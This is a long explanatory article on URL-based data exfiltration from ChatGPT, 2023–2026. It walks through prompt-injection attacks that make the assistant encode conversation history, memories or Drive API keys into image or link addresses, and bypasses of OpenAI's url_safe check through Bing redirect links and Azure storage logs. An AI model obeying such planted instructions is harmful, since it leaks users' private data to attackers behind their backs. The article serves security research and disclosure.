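# How OpenAI changed ChatGPT's image, link and browsing rules after data-leak reports, 2023 to 2026

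## How a web address can carry a conversation out of ChatGPT

When OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, it worked only with what the user typed. It can now show images and links in its answers, search the web, open pages, read files and look into outside accounts such as a mailbox. Since 2023, security researchers have shown that an outsider can use these abilities to steal data. The outsider plants text on a web page or in an email that causes ChatGPT to write part of the user's conversation into a web address. A browser or server then requests that address from a machine the outsider controls. This unauthorized removal of data through a web address is called URL-based exfiltration. OpenAI has added controls on the images ChatGPT displays, the links it offers and the pages it opens, but researchers have found ways around several of them.

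### Instructions hidden in what ChatGPT reads

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes in everything as one run of text, including OpenAI's standing instructions, the user's request, and the contents of any page or email it has to process. Nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from the content the model is working on. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a page, email or file, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) described how an attacker can do this without interacting with the model directly, and demonstrated it on real products, including the GPT-4 chat in Microsoft's Bing.

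OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to answer the emails that came in overnight. One of the emails is from an attacker, and its text tricks the model into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker.

Hidden instructions do no harm by themselves. *The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of how such attacks get past the defenses of AI agents, lists three conditions for a leak: confidential material in what the model is working with, untrusted outside content that the model reads, and an ability to act on the outside world. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) lists two things the attacker needs, a "source" (a way to influence the system) and a "sink" (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). Requesting a web address is a sink, and controls on addresses try to stop data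 from leaving that way without removing the injected instructions.

OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier, because safety training makes the model refuse. *The Framing Gap* offers some support for this. None of its 48 valid trials against ChatGPT produced a leak, while the model that developers use through a programming interface leaked in up to 100% of cases. The researchers could not see inside ChatGPT, so they did not explain the difference. However, they also found that written rules can fail. A confidentiality rule that forbade disclosure "in any form" cut leaks from 31.9% to zero, but leaks rose to 48.8% under a rule that named specific behaviors without that phrase. Because protection can depend this much on wording, a separate barrier at the point where data leaves is worth having.

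### Why requesting an address gives it away

When a browser loads anything from the web, it sends the server a request containing the address it wants. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) illustrates the danger with an address made up of an invented server name, attacker.example, a page called "collect", and a field called "data" that holds something private. The server's name determines where the request goes, and the rest of the address is sent along as text. Whoever writes the address can put almost anything in that text.

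Suppose the private value is the user's email address. Once a browser or server requests the full web address, the attacker can read the email address in the receiving server's log, the record of requests that most websites keep. This works even if no page called "collect" exists, because the request reaches the server before the server returns an error.

This method relies on the web working as designed. The HTTP standard (RFC Editor, 2022), which governs how browsers and servers communicate, warns that addresses are "intended to be shared, not secured" and that many servers, browsers and intermediate machines log or display them. It advises keeping sensitive information out of addresses. Browsers send the server everything in an address except what follows a # sign. Encryption does not prevent the leak, because the attacker owns the server that receives the address. *Never Send Sensitive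 Information in the URL, Even Over HTTPS* (Miessler, 2015) points out that a secure connection hides the address from eavesdroppers on the way, but the server at the other end still receives it and often logs it.

The data does not have to be readable in the address. An attacker can use an injection to tell the model to encode it first, for example in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The attacker can also prepare a list of fixed addresses and work out the data from which ones the model uses, so no single address contains anything private.

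### Image, link and page

A request can leave through three channels. They differ in which machine sends the request, whether the user has to click, and who could notice it.

| Channel | What sends the request | Click needed? | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in ChatGPT's answer | The user's browser or app | No | The user, if a picture looks odd; anyone monitoring the user's device or network |
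| Link in ChatGPT's answer | The user's browser | Yes | The user, by reading the address before clicking; the same monitors |
| Page that ChatGPT opens | OpenAI's servers | No | OpenAI |

The image channel depends on Markdown, a simple notation that ChatGPT uses to format its answers. An image in Markdown is a web address with some punctuation around it, and the user's browser fetches the image as soon as the answer appears. The programmer Simon Willison explained that a successful injection makes the model encode data and put it in the address of an image on an outside server, so that displaying the image sends the data to that server (Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*). The image can be a single transparent dot, which the user would not see. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by the security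 researcher Johann Rehberger, calls the exploit zero-click, meaning that it needs no click beyond the victim's ordinary use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's first control, a check named url_safe that researchers noticed in December 2023, addressed this channel.

In the basic version of a link attack, described by the security firm PromptArmor, the model outputs a link to the attacker's site with the user's data in the address, and clicking the link sends the data. A careful user could spot a long, strange address, but few people read addresses that closely, and the link text can hide the address. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025), a report by another security company, adds that people tend to trust ChatGPT and may be more willing to click on links it gives them. Some messaging apps also fetch a preview of every link they display, which sends the same request without a click.

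When ChatGPT opens a page itself, the request comes from OpenAI's own machines, which is called a server-side fetch. In 2025 Radware, which sells network security products, demonstrated a leak through such a request in Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to thirty minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* calls such leaks more dangerous and harder to mitigate than leaks through the user's screen. Radware has a commercial interest in that ranking, but its reasoning is sound. Companies watch for data theft on their own networks, on employees' devices and in browsers, but this request passes through none of them and nothing appears on the user's screen.

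The answer a user sees may reveal little about a leak. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested a different system, an AI agent that ran entirely on the researchers' own machines and automatically previewed web addresses. Planted instructions made the agent send out a request about 89% of the time, while it still gave the user a harmless-looking reply. Checks that examined only the agent's output missed 95% of the successful attacks. The evidence was in the network traffic, and when ChatGPT opens a page, OpenAI can see that traffic but the user can't. These rates apply only to the test agent and don't measure how often ChatGPT would fail.

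### What a hijacked ChatGPT can read

OpenAI says that in the attacks it sees against ChatGPT, the attacker most often tries to make the assistant pass a secret from a conversation to a third party. The secret may be as small as an email address or the title of a document, which are OpenAI's own examples. Uploaded files are exposed in the same way, because their text becomes part of the conversation once ChatGPT reads them.

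Saved memories are notes about the user that ChatGPT keeps from one conversation to the next, either at the user's request or because the system rates something as important. Tenable found the feature switched on by default. ChatGPT adds the notes to its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's first message, so an injection in June can reach a detail the user mentioned in March.

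Connected accounts hold the most. A connector is a link between ChatGPT and an outside service, and the services that Radware lists for Deep Research include:

- Gmail, Outlook and the Google and Outlook calendars
- Google Drive, Dropbox, Box and SharePoint, which store files
- Microsoft Teams, Notion, Linear and HubSpot, which hold workplace messages, notes and customer records
- GitHub, where programmers keep code

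Connectors increase the danger because they bring in both private data and text written by strangers. Anyone can send an email or a calendar invitation, and an outsider can often share a document or comment on a public code project. Radware demonstrated its attack only through Gmail but argued that the same pattern would work through the other services, since each one feeds text to the model.

### How ChatGPT searched and opened pages in 2025

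Web pages are the other main way for planted text to reach ChatGPT. Tenable worked out how ChatGPT handled them by extracting the system prompt and running experiments, mostly on the GPT-4o version. The prompt listed a web tool with two commands. The first, search, sends one or more queries to a search engine and returns a list of sites with short extracts. ChatGPT answers from the extracts alone if they are sufficient. Otherwise, or when the user supplies an address, it loads a page with the second command, open_url.

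Tenable concluded that ChatGPT uses a separate, less capable model called SearchGPT to read the opened page, then either passes on that model's output unchanged or reworks it into an answer. Tenable also concluded that SearchGPT has no access to the user's memories or the conversation. In one test, the researchers stored a memory requesting emojis in every response, but SearchGPT's answers had none. The model also identified itself as SearchGPT while browsing and as ChatGPT otherwise. This evidence is decent but indirect, since models can fail to follow a stored preference and can misidentify themselves.

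The design makes sense as a safety measure because Tenable found the browsing model "extremely susceptible" to injection, and a hijacked model can't leak private data it can't see. Planting the instructions was easy. In one case, the researchers left them in the comments under a blog post on their own site, and SearchGPT followed them when asked for a summary. In another, they built websites on obscure subjects and served the hidden instructions only to visitors that looked like SearchGPT, so that search engines would index a harmless page. Asking ChatGPT about one of those subjects was then enough to trigger the attack.

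The separation was incomplete because SearchGPT's output goes back into the conversation. Tenable got SearchGPT to end its answer with new instructions. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT, which has access to the memories, reread the conversation and followed those instructions. In Radware's test, Deep Research had even less separation because the same agent read the user's mailbox and opened web addresses.

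### Redirects, allow-lists, content policies and crawlers

OpenAI's controls, and the ways around them, involve redirects and domain allow-lists. A redirect is a server's reply that sends the browser to a different address, usually without asking the user. A domain allow-list is a list of websites that a program may contact freely, while it blocks or flags requests to any others. OpenAI notes that if a program checks only the first site in a chain of redirects, an attacker can sometimes go through a trusted site that redirects to an untrusted one.

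A Content-Security-Policy, defined in W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), is a set of rules that a website sends with a page to limit what the browser may load or run there. According to Embrace The Red, Microsoft used one in May 2023 to stop Bing Chat from loading images in general. Such a policy works inside the user's browser, so it can block leaks through images but has no effect on a page that a company's servers open.

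A crawler is a program that moves through the public web and records the addresses it finds, as search engines do. OpenAI later added a control that allowed ChatGPT to open an address automatically if a crawler with no access to user data had already recorded it.

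## The first reports and the image check of December 2023

### Who found the image leak

Johann Rehberger of Embrace The Red reported the image leak to OpenAI on 9 April 2023. He wrote in *ChatGPT Plugins* that a software engineer named Roman Samoilenko had discovered it at the end of March, and that he found it independently a few days later. Rehberger had nothing to gain by crediting Samoilenko, so his account is good evidence that Samoilenko was first. Samoilenko reported in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* that he tested the attack on the ChatGPT version of 14 March, which is consistent with Rehberger's account. Samoilenko's write-up was public by 14 April, when Willison linked to it.

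Samoilenko's version relied on users pasting copied text into ChatGPT without rereading it. When a user copies text from the attacker's website, a script on the page adds instructions to it. These instructions tell ChatGPT to end its answer with a transparent image, one pixel wide, whose address contains something from the conversation. In one test, ChatGPT corrected a piece of code for the user and sent the corrected code to Samoilenko's server. He could also make ChatGPT add such an image to every later answer in the same chat.

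The attack was unreliable because ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Samoilenko found it easy to extract the user's earlier messages or code, but very difficult to extract passwords. He still concluded that OpenAI shouldn't let ChatGPT answer with Markdown images at all.

Rehberger warned OpenAI that the attack would soon work without any pasting. OpenAI was introducing plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services and would bring strangers' text into the conversation. By his account, OpenAI replied that displaying Markdown images was a feature and that it planned no changes. In 2026 Embrace The Red added that the exchange took place by email because in early 2023 OpenAI had no bug bounty program to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Collins wrote in *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw* that Rehberger received no response, but Rehberger's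 own posts record replies from OpenAI, though none promised a fix.

### Plugins and a GPT that stole conversations

Rehberger then published a series of demonstrations that made the leak easier to trigger, longer lasting or able to carry more data. *ChatGPT Plugins* showed the remote attack he had warned about. When a user asked ChatGPT to read a web page through the WebPilot plugin, hidden instructions on the page made ChatGPT summarize the earlier conversation, put the summary into an image address and display the image. Rehberger's server received text the user had typed earlier in the chat, including a string that looked like a password. In another test, the hidden instructions made ChatGPT search for flights through a second plugin, Expedia's. He suggested keeping the conversation history away from plugins and building image display as a separate feature, so that ordinary text from the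 model couldn't trigger it.

The leak could also last beyond a single chat. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* used the setting where users write standing instructions for all their conversations. A malicious entry there made ChatGPT send out a summary of every exchange as it happened. Rehberger wrote that a fix in April would have been straightforward and cheap.

In September 2023 Rehberger found a way around the difficulty of sending a lot of data in a web address. Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* described hidden instructions that told ChatGPT to record the whole conversation with whatever plugin was available. Some plugins could produce a document, a diagram or a narrated video. The plugin stored the result online and returned a link, which the instructions told ChatGPT to put in an image address so that the attacker would receive it.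 Because the image leaked only a short link to the full copy, capping the length of image addresses would not have solved the problem. Rehberger sent OpenAI a draft on 23 September and got only an automated reply. He also noted that OpenAI had classed his April report as "won't fix".

In November 2023 OpenAI released GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can set up with their own instructions and share. Rehberger built one that offered to play tic-tac-toe. Before the game it asked for personal details, such as an email address and a password, and sent whatever the user typed to his server through a hidden image. This attack didn't need an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker had written the GPT's instructions.

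OpenAI screened GPTs before publication. According to Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents*, the screening rejected the first version of Rehberger's GPT, which contained words such as "steal" and "malicious". Rehberger reworded the instructions, and the GPT passed. He limited access to people who had the link, to keep it out of OpenAI's planned store. He reported the GPT on 13 November, and OpenAI closed the ticket two days later as "Not Applicable". He published the demonstration in December, after OpenAI had not answered two follow-up messages.

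### Microsoft's fix for Bing Chat

Rehberger had reported the same flaw in Bing Chat to Microsoft on 8 April, a day before he wrote to OpenAI. He showed in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* that text on a web page, such as a comment or an advertisement, could take over the chat while a user had the page open. After two turns of conversation, Bing Chat followed the planted text and wrote an image address that contained an encoded summary of the page and the chat, including a secret from further down the page.

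Microsoft acknowledged the problem and told Rehberger on 15 June that it had fixed it, just under ten weeks after his report. His 2026 account dates the fix to May, but the timeline he published in 2023 gives the June date and is probably more accurate because he wrote it closer to the events. When he repeated his earlier attacks, they failed.

He attributed this at least partly to a new Content-Security-Policy. The policy still allowed images from four Bing domains, which Bing Chat needed for features such as showing pictures it had created. The browser blocked images from any other site, so nobody had to judge whether a particular address contained private data.

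The flaw was common. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) listed eleven products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Discord in which he had found and reported it. When he published the tic-tac-toe demonstration, he noted that Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had already fixed the flaw in their chatbots.

### How url_safe works

Later in December 2023, Rehberger demonstrated the leak live with a volunteer, and his server received the conversation. The next day he found that ChatGPT's web version had begun to check images. The check came more than eight months after his first report and soon after his public demonstration, which suggests but doesn't prove that the publicity played a part.

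*A New Era in LLM Security* (2024) criticized OpenAI for placing no constraint between the model's output and the interface that displays it. The url_safe check added one. Rehberger worked out the sequence by watching the traffic between his browser and OpenAI:

1. The model writes an answer that contains an image address. If an injection has succeeded, the address may include part of the conversation.
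2. Before loading the image, ChatGPT's interface in the browser sends the address to url_safe, an endpoint on OpenAI's servers. An endpoint is an address at which a server answers requests from other programs. The request also identifies the conversation.
3. The endpoint returns a verdict, which is either "safe: true" or "safe: false".
4. If the verdict is true, the browser fetches the image and shows it. If it is false, the interface leaves the image out and the browser never contacts the outside server.

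Sending the full URL to OpenAI in the second step reveals nothing new to the company, because it already has the conversation. Rehberger tested a URL on his own server that contained an email address. The endpoint returned false, and his server received nothing.

Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) found that the check had expanded beyond images to hyperlinks and other kinds of links. If a link failed the check, ChatGPT removed it from its answer.

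### What still got through on the first day

Rehberger's quick tests showed that ChatGPT still displayed some images from arbitrary websites, and he couldn't tell why it withheld others. He prepared 36 image addresses on his server, one for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT displayed the images at nine of them. It displayed an image called a.png but not one called d.png in the same folder.

The nine that passed were enough for a small leak. Rehberger had ChatGPT load one image per character, which sent the word "hi" to his server in two requests. This method was slower and carried much less data than the original, which could send a summary of the whole chat in a single image. The user was also more likely to notice a row of unexplained pictures, and OpenAI could spot the pattern if it monitored the requests to url_safe. Rehberger suggested limiting each answer to one image, or at most a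 handful, which would have slowed this kind of leak further.

### What outsiders inferred about the criteria

OpenAI didn't explain how url_safe classified addresses as safe or unsafe. Rehberger guessed that it might look up each address in Microsoft's Bing search index to see whether the image already existed. In November 2025 Tenable listed four factors it believed the check considered, which were whether the domain, any subdomain and any parameters were trusted, and the context of the conversation. A subdomain is an extra name in front of the main one, like "img" in img.example.com. Parameters are the named fields at the end of an address. Tenable inferred these factors from outside OpenAI and presented the list as partial.

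Other tests support parts of it. In *From ChatBot To SpyBot*, Imperva, another security company, tried many strings on the endpoint and compared the verdicts. Schwartzman (2024), in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, looked at how ChatGPT opened pages, a different function that seemed to follow a similar rule.

| Factor inferred by Tenable | Supporting observations |
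|---|---|
| Trust in the domain | Imperva found that addresses on openai.com passed with any subdomain, page name or parameters |
| Subdomain | Imperva found that a bare domain passed but that most subdomains failed; a few domains, such as google.com, passed with any subdomain |
| Parameters | Rehberger's address with an email address in a parameter failed |
| Context of the conversation | Imperva found that an address passed if it already appeared in text the user had supplied; Schwartzman found that ChatGPT opened a page only if its address was in the prompt |

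The treatment of subdomains makes sense as a defense against leaks, because a domain's owner can create any number of subdomains for free and encode data in them. An attacker can also encode data by choosing among several domains, but has to buy each one, and Imperva put the cost at one or two dollars per domain.

Checking whether an address has already appeared in the conversation targets the leak most directly, because an injection normally needs ChatGPT to compose a new address containing the stolen data. Imperva concluded that this check was a plain text search. The string didn't have to be a valid web address, and it passed if it matched any part of the user's content. That content included custom instructions, which an attacker may have tampered with, so finding an address there didn't prove that the user had chosen it.

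These findings don't fully explain the check. A text search doesn't obviously explain why a.png passed and d.png failed in Rehberger's test. OpenAI may have changed the rules between his test and Imperva's, or the check may have used information that neither he nor Imperva could see.

### The first criticisms

Rehberger called the check a step in the right direction. He saw an advantage in having one central service make all the decisions, because OpenAI could use it to watch for attacks and might one day let business customers set stricter rules.

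Rehberger's main objection to the design was that the check ran only when the user's app called url_safe. An attacker who controlled only the model's output couldn't stop ChatGPT's web interface from making that call, so the design was sound where OpenAI had installed it. But OpenAI had to add the call to each app separately, and the iPhone app didn't have it yet. Rehberger thought OpenAI should run the check on its own servers, so that it would cover all apps at once.

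Rehberger also objected that the rules behind url_safe were secret. Anyone can read a Content-Security-Policy in their browser and see which sites it allows, but only OpenAI knew how url_safe decided. He said that publishing the rules would increase confidence in the fix, and he hoped that OpenAI wasn't relying on a language model alone to make the decision. The argument that secret rules are harder to evade was weak here, because the browser's calls revealed the endpoint, and anyone could submit addresses to it and read the verdicts. Imperva reconstructed much of the logic this way, and an attacker could have done the same.

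Willison called the check "half-baked" because OpenAI had chosen to filter images from outside websites instead of blocking them. He expected attackers to get around the filter, for example by hiding data in subdomains or file names. Imperva's tests suggest that OpenAI had considered subdomains, but Rehberger had already shown with nine images that file names could leak data.

### What a server-side check or a full block would have changed

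With a server-side check, OpenAI would have examined each answer before sending it to the user and removed any image address that failed. This would have protected both the web version and the phone apps. It would also have hidden the endpoint, so outsiders could have tested the rules only by getting ChatGPT to produce images and seeing which appeared.

Running the check on a server would probably have slowed some answers. ChatGPT shows its answers as it writes them, and Rehberger suspected that OpenAI had put the check in the browser to keep it that way. A server would have to hold back an image address until the model had finished writing it and the check was complete. The delay would affect only answers with images or links, so it seems a small drawback. Moving the check wouldn't have improved its results, though, and a.png would still have passed. OpenAI seems to have eventually moved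 toward a server-side check. In 2025 Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* noted that the user's browser no longer exposed url_safe.

A full block on outside images would have been a stronger fix for the web in 2023 than judging each one. The browser would have refused all 36 of Rehberger's test images, and outsiders could easily have confirmed the rule. But ChatGPT could no longer have shown a photograph from a news site or a diagram from an encyclopedia. OpenAI argued in 2026 that rigid lists of approved sites give users a bad experience, because frequent warnings and false alarms teach people to click through without thinking. That is a good argument about links but a weaker one about images, which an app can leave out without asking the user anything. Microsoft had also shown that a chatbot could keep the pictures it created while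 refusing those from elsewhere.

A block can still fail through the addresses it allows. Microsoft's Copilot assistant had a Content-Security-Policy, but a later attack called EchoLeak got around it. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the attacker pointed an image at an approved Microsoft Teams address that fetched link previews. The browser allowed the request, and Microsoft's server passed it on to the attacker. Willison described a simpler failure at the software company Salesforce, whose policy still trusted an expired domain. Researchers registered the domain and used it to collect data about sales leads. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the Copilot attack, recommends combining a Content-Security-Policy with controls on what the company's servers may contact. ChatGPT would also have needed those controls for the pages it opens from OpenAI's servers.

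## Bypasses through domains the check trusted

In late 2024 and 2025, researchers got past ChatGPT's url_safe check by using large, reputable websites that it approved. Approved addresses had caused similar trouble for Microsoft and Salesforce. Some domains redirect visitors elsewhere, so an approved address can lead to a server that OpenAI knows nothing about. Others rent space to the public, so an attacker can open an account and collect stolen data there without a redirect.

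### A Bing address for every indexed site

Tenable noticed that url_safe always approved addresses on bing.com, Microsoft's search site. OpenAI may have trusted the domain because ChatGPT's search seemed to rely partly on Bing's index.

Bing's search results don't link straight to the websites they list. Each result uses a tracking link, an address beginning with bing.com/ck/a that redirects the browser to the website. Every site in Bing's index therefore has an address on bing.com as well as its own. Tenable used these links to get past the check:

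1. The attacker sets up a website and gets Bing to index it.
2. The attacker searches for the site on Bing and copies its tracking link from the results.
3. An injection makes ChatGPT put the tracking link in an answer, either as an image or as a link to click.
4. ChatGPT's interface sends the link to url_safe, which approves it because it is on bing.com.
5. The browser requests the link, and Bing redirects the browser to the attacker's site.

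Tenable called this "an open redirect as a service" in its advisory. An open redirect is a page that forwards visitors to any address an outsider chooses, and companies usually treat one as a bug. The attacker didn't need a bug here because Bing normally redirects people to outside sites.

Getting a site into the index was also fairly easy, as Tenable had shown with its planted websites on obscure subjects. A search engine lists pages that people might want to find, so a listing is little evidence that the owner is honest.

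Bing creates the tracking links and an attacker can't alter them, so a single link can't carry a password or email address that the attacker doesn't already know. Tenable got around this limit by indexing a separate page for each letter and having ChatGPT use the links in sequence.

The limit made no difference to phishing, where the attacker only needs the user to visit a fake site. SearchGPT, the separate model that reads web pages for ChatGPT, couldn't see the user's private data, but in one demonstration a comment under a blog post made it add a malicious link to the end of its summary.

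OpenAI could have blocked this bypass while still trusting Bing. When Bing redirects a browser, its reply includes the next address. A server running the check could read that reply and test the second address before anything contacted it.

### Six requests for an update

Tenable asked OpenAI for a security contact on 10 December 2024. OpenAI asked for the report, received it and acknowledged it the same day. Tenable asked for an update a week later. OpenAI's last action in Tenable's timeline was adding another person to the email conversation on 3 January 2025. Tenable asked again on 12 and 26 January, 9 and 23 February and 4 March. It then published the finding as advisory TRA-2025-06, rated it medium severity and noted that OpenAI had not yet deployed a solution.

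This is Tenable's record, and OpenAI may have been working on the problem without telling the researchers. OpenAI did answer some questions about the planted websites, which Tenable had reported the same month. According to the timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025), OpenAI wrote on 27 January and 7 March that it would ask the relevant teams. But it gave no date for that fix either, and Tenable published the advisory on 24 March, again with no solution.

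The first sign of a change came in July, when OpenAI replied to Tenable about another problem. Tenable had found that a link could make ChatGPT open with a prompt filled in and submit it automatically. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), OpenAI said on 11 July that it had added protection against automatic submission and improved the behavior of "safe_url", which is almost certainly the same check under a slightly different name. The reply didn't explain the improvement, so it is unclear whether Bing links still passed.

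### Conversation injection

The Bing links gave Tenable a way to send data out, but SearchGPT, the model it could easily hijack, had no private data. Tenable still had to reach ChatGPT to get any.

Tenable had SearchGPT write the next injection, a technique it named conversation injection. Hidden text in a blog comment made SearchGPT end its summary with instructions for ChatGPT. The summary became part of the conversation, so when the user sent another message, ChatGPT reread the instructions among what looked like its own earlier answers and followed them. Its reply included images with Bing addresses, which sent private information to Tenable's server.

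This version of the attack worked only if the user sent a second message, so someone who read the summary and closed the chat would not have lost any data. Follow-up questions are common enough, though, that the attacker wouldn't have to wait long for a victim.

The instructions would also have looked suspicious at the end of a summary, but Tenable found a bug that hid them. ChatGPT's website displays program code in a box called a code block, and it didn't show any text after the first word on the line that opened the block. The user saw an ordinary answer, but ChatGPT could still read the hidden instructions.

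SearchGPT's output could make ChatGPT save a new memory. Tenable used this to store an instruction to leak private information in every answer, so the leak continued in later conversations. ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice when it saved the instruction, which gave an attentive user some warning.

Tenable reported the memory attack separately and had trouble submitting the report. By December 2024 OpenAI ran a bug bounty program through Bugcrowd, and OpenAI's support staff insisted that Tenable use it. Tenable said it couldn't. The timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* shows that on 30 December support called the program the only way to get help, but another OpenAI employee then confirmed that Tenable was already writing to the correct address. Tenable sent the full report that day. The timeline ends with an update request on 16 March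 2025, and Tenable listed no solution.

Separating the two models still helped, because the attacker needed an extra step and had to wait for another message. It would have helped more if ChatGPT had treated SearchGPT's answers as untrusted, like web pages, but they entered the conversation as ordinary text from the assistant.

### What still worked with GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In November, Tenable reported that several of the flaws and demonstrations still worked with the newer model. Tenable's screenshots show which ones it had reproduced.

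| Demonstration | Used the Bing bypass? | Shown with |
|---|---|---|
| A blog comment adds a phishing link to a summary | Yes | GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
| A blog comment leads to data theft through conversation injection | Yes | GPT-5 |
| A planted website hijacks the answer to a search question | No | GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
| A saved memory leaks data in every conversation | Yes | GPT-4o |

The Bing bypass unsurprisingly survived the change of model. A new model might be better at refusing injected instructions, but url_safe is separate from the model and checks addresses the same way whichever model wrote them.

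The screenshots show that Bing links passed the check at some point after GPT-5 became available, but Tenable didn't date its tests, so the links may no longer have passed in November. Tenable said that OpenAI had fixed some of the flaws and that several remained, but it didn't specify which, as TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws* pointed out. According to Embrace The Red, stronger url_safe checks arrived around August 2025 and stopped Rehberger's attacks, which used a different trusted domain.

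### Storage space with a request log

Rehberger had reported his bypasses to OpenAI in early October 2024, two months before Tenable wrote to the company. He presented them at Black Hat Europe, a security conference, and described them in Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*. To leak data this way, he explained, an attacker needs a site that url_safe approves, that accepts data in an ordinary web request, and that lets the attacker see what arrived, for example in a log.

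GitHub, which Microsoft owns, shows why the third condition matters. Rehberger used it to take remote control of a ChatGPT account. When the user asked ChatGPT to look at a GitHub issue, a page for discussing software problems, hidden text there made ChatGPT save a memory. From then on, ChatGPT opened another GitHub issue at the start of each new conversation and followed the instructions there. ChatGPT stored copies of pages it had opened and would not have fetched new instructions from the same address, so Rehberger numbered the issues and had ChatGPT keep count.

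This let him change the user's memories and make ChatGPT generate images, but he couldn't use GitHub to collect data. ChatGPT could send text to GitHub in a web address, but only Microsoft could read the server logs where that text ended up.

Rehberger solved the problem with Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's cloud service for storing files. Each customer chooses an account name, which becomes a subdomain of blob.core.windows.net, and can turn on a log of requests to the account. He opened an account, told ChatGPT to send private information there, and read it in his log. An attacker can write anything into such an address, so one request can carry far more information than a fixed Bing link.

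The check seems to have approved every customer's subdomain on windows.net, along with whatever the attacker added to the address. Imperva had found that it treated openai.com the same way, which is reasonable because OpenAI controls all of that site's subdomains. A windows.net subdomain, however, may belong to anyone with an Azure account. The check treated subdomains strictly on most other sites, so this exception removed a protection that OpenAI had apparently built on purpose.

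Rehberger recommended that OpenAI revisit url_safe and ask users to confirm new memories. He also suggested that ChatGPT stop using its tools automatically once a conversation contains untrusted text. That would have reduced the danger from every domain, but it would also have disrupted ordinary research, which normally involves reading a page and then looking something up elsewhere.

### Stealing the history of other chats

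The Azure bypass still worked when Rehberger returned to it in 2025. By then ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, and he found that it placed material from them in a system prompt section on recent conversations. An injection in one chat could therefore access what the user had discussed in others.

He showed this in a post on 1 August 2025. Hidden instructions in a web page or PDF made ChatGPT copy the recent chat history into the address of an image on his Azure account. When ChatGPT displayed the image, the history appeared in his log. Willison, in *The Summer of Johann*, identified the basic mistake as approving an Azure domain where anyone can create storage and turn on logs.

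Almost ten months had passed since the October report. Rehberger said he had contacted OpenAI several times in the month before publication and received no update. He published the method but held back the exact text of the injection until OpenAI fixed the flaw. On Embrace The Red, he named apache.org as a second approved domain where he could inspect the logs, but did not explain how.

### AgentFlayer and the files in Google Drive

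The security company Zenity used Azure storage to steal files from a connected account. The attack, described in Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, starts with a document containing instructions in tiny white letters, which a person can't see on a white page. When the victim uploads the document to ChatGPT and asks for a summary, ChatGPT follows the hidden instructions instead. It searches the victim's connected Google Drive for API keys, the secret codes that let programs use an online service, and puts them in an image address.

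Zenity's first attempt failed because url_safe blocked the image address, which pointed to an outside service that developers use for testing. No picture appeared and no keys leaked. Zenity then changed the address to point to an image in its own Azure account. This time ChatGPT displayed the image, and the request log contained the keys.

Zenity says that changing the destination got the attack past the check, which suggests that url_safe alone had stopped the first attempt. Neither the model's training nor the connector had protected the keys.

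Zenity had also presented the request as coming from a developer who urgently needed the keys to meet a deadline, and believed this story helped get ChatGPT to handle sensitive data. That is plausible, but Zenity reported no test without the story, so the demonstration doesn't show how much difference the story made.

The victim had to connect Google Drive, upload the attacker's document and ask ChatGPT about it, but nothing after that needed a click. An OECD incident database entry dated 6 August, *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025), slightly overstates this by describing the attack as requiring no user interaction. Zenity argued that people upload other people's files all the time, and that a dishonest employee could hide instructions in many of a company's documents and wait.

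Zenity warned that SharePoint, GitHub and other connectors were exposed in the same way. It demonstrated the attack only with Google Drive, but the warning is reasonable because the last step, loading the image, doesn't depend on where the data came from.

### OpenAI's argument against trusted-site lists

In January 2026 OpenAI said that a list of well-known websites helps but isn't enough, because sites on the list can redirect elsewhere and a strict list produces constant warnings. Tenable had reported the redirect weakness more than thirteen months earlier.

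OpenAI didn't mention shared hosting, which is the stronger argument against trusting domains. Following each redirect to its destination would expose a malicious Bing link but not the Azure attacks, because in those the approved domain was the destination.

OpenAI could have removed Bing and windows.net from its list of approved sites, and Rehberger wanted it to publish the rest so that outsiders could look for similar mistakes. But a safe list would require someone to examine everything each domain offers, and to check again whenever the domain's owner added something. That includes redirects, rented storage and features like the Microsoft Teams preview service that EchoLeak exploited. More careful reviewers would approve fewer domains, which would bring back the problem of too many warnings.

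OpenAI decided to judge the complete address instead of the site's reputation, so that it could say "this exact URL is one we can treat as safe to fetch automatically". An ordinary picture in an Azure account could still pass that standard, but not if a victim's API keys were added to the end of its address. The Bing links are a harder case, because each one exists before the attack begins and contains nothing private.

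## ShadowLeak and the rule against modifying addresses

The url_safe check runs only when ChatGPT's interface is about to display an image or a link. When ChatGPT opens a page to read it, there is nothing to display yet, so OpenAI's servers request the page without that check. Any data in the address has already left OpenAI's servers by the time the user sees an answer.

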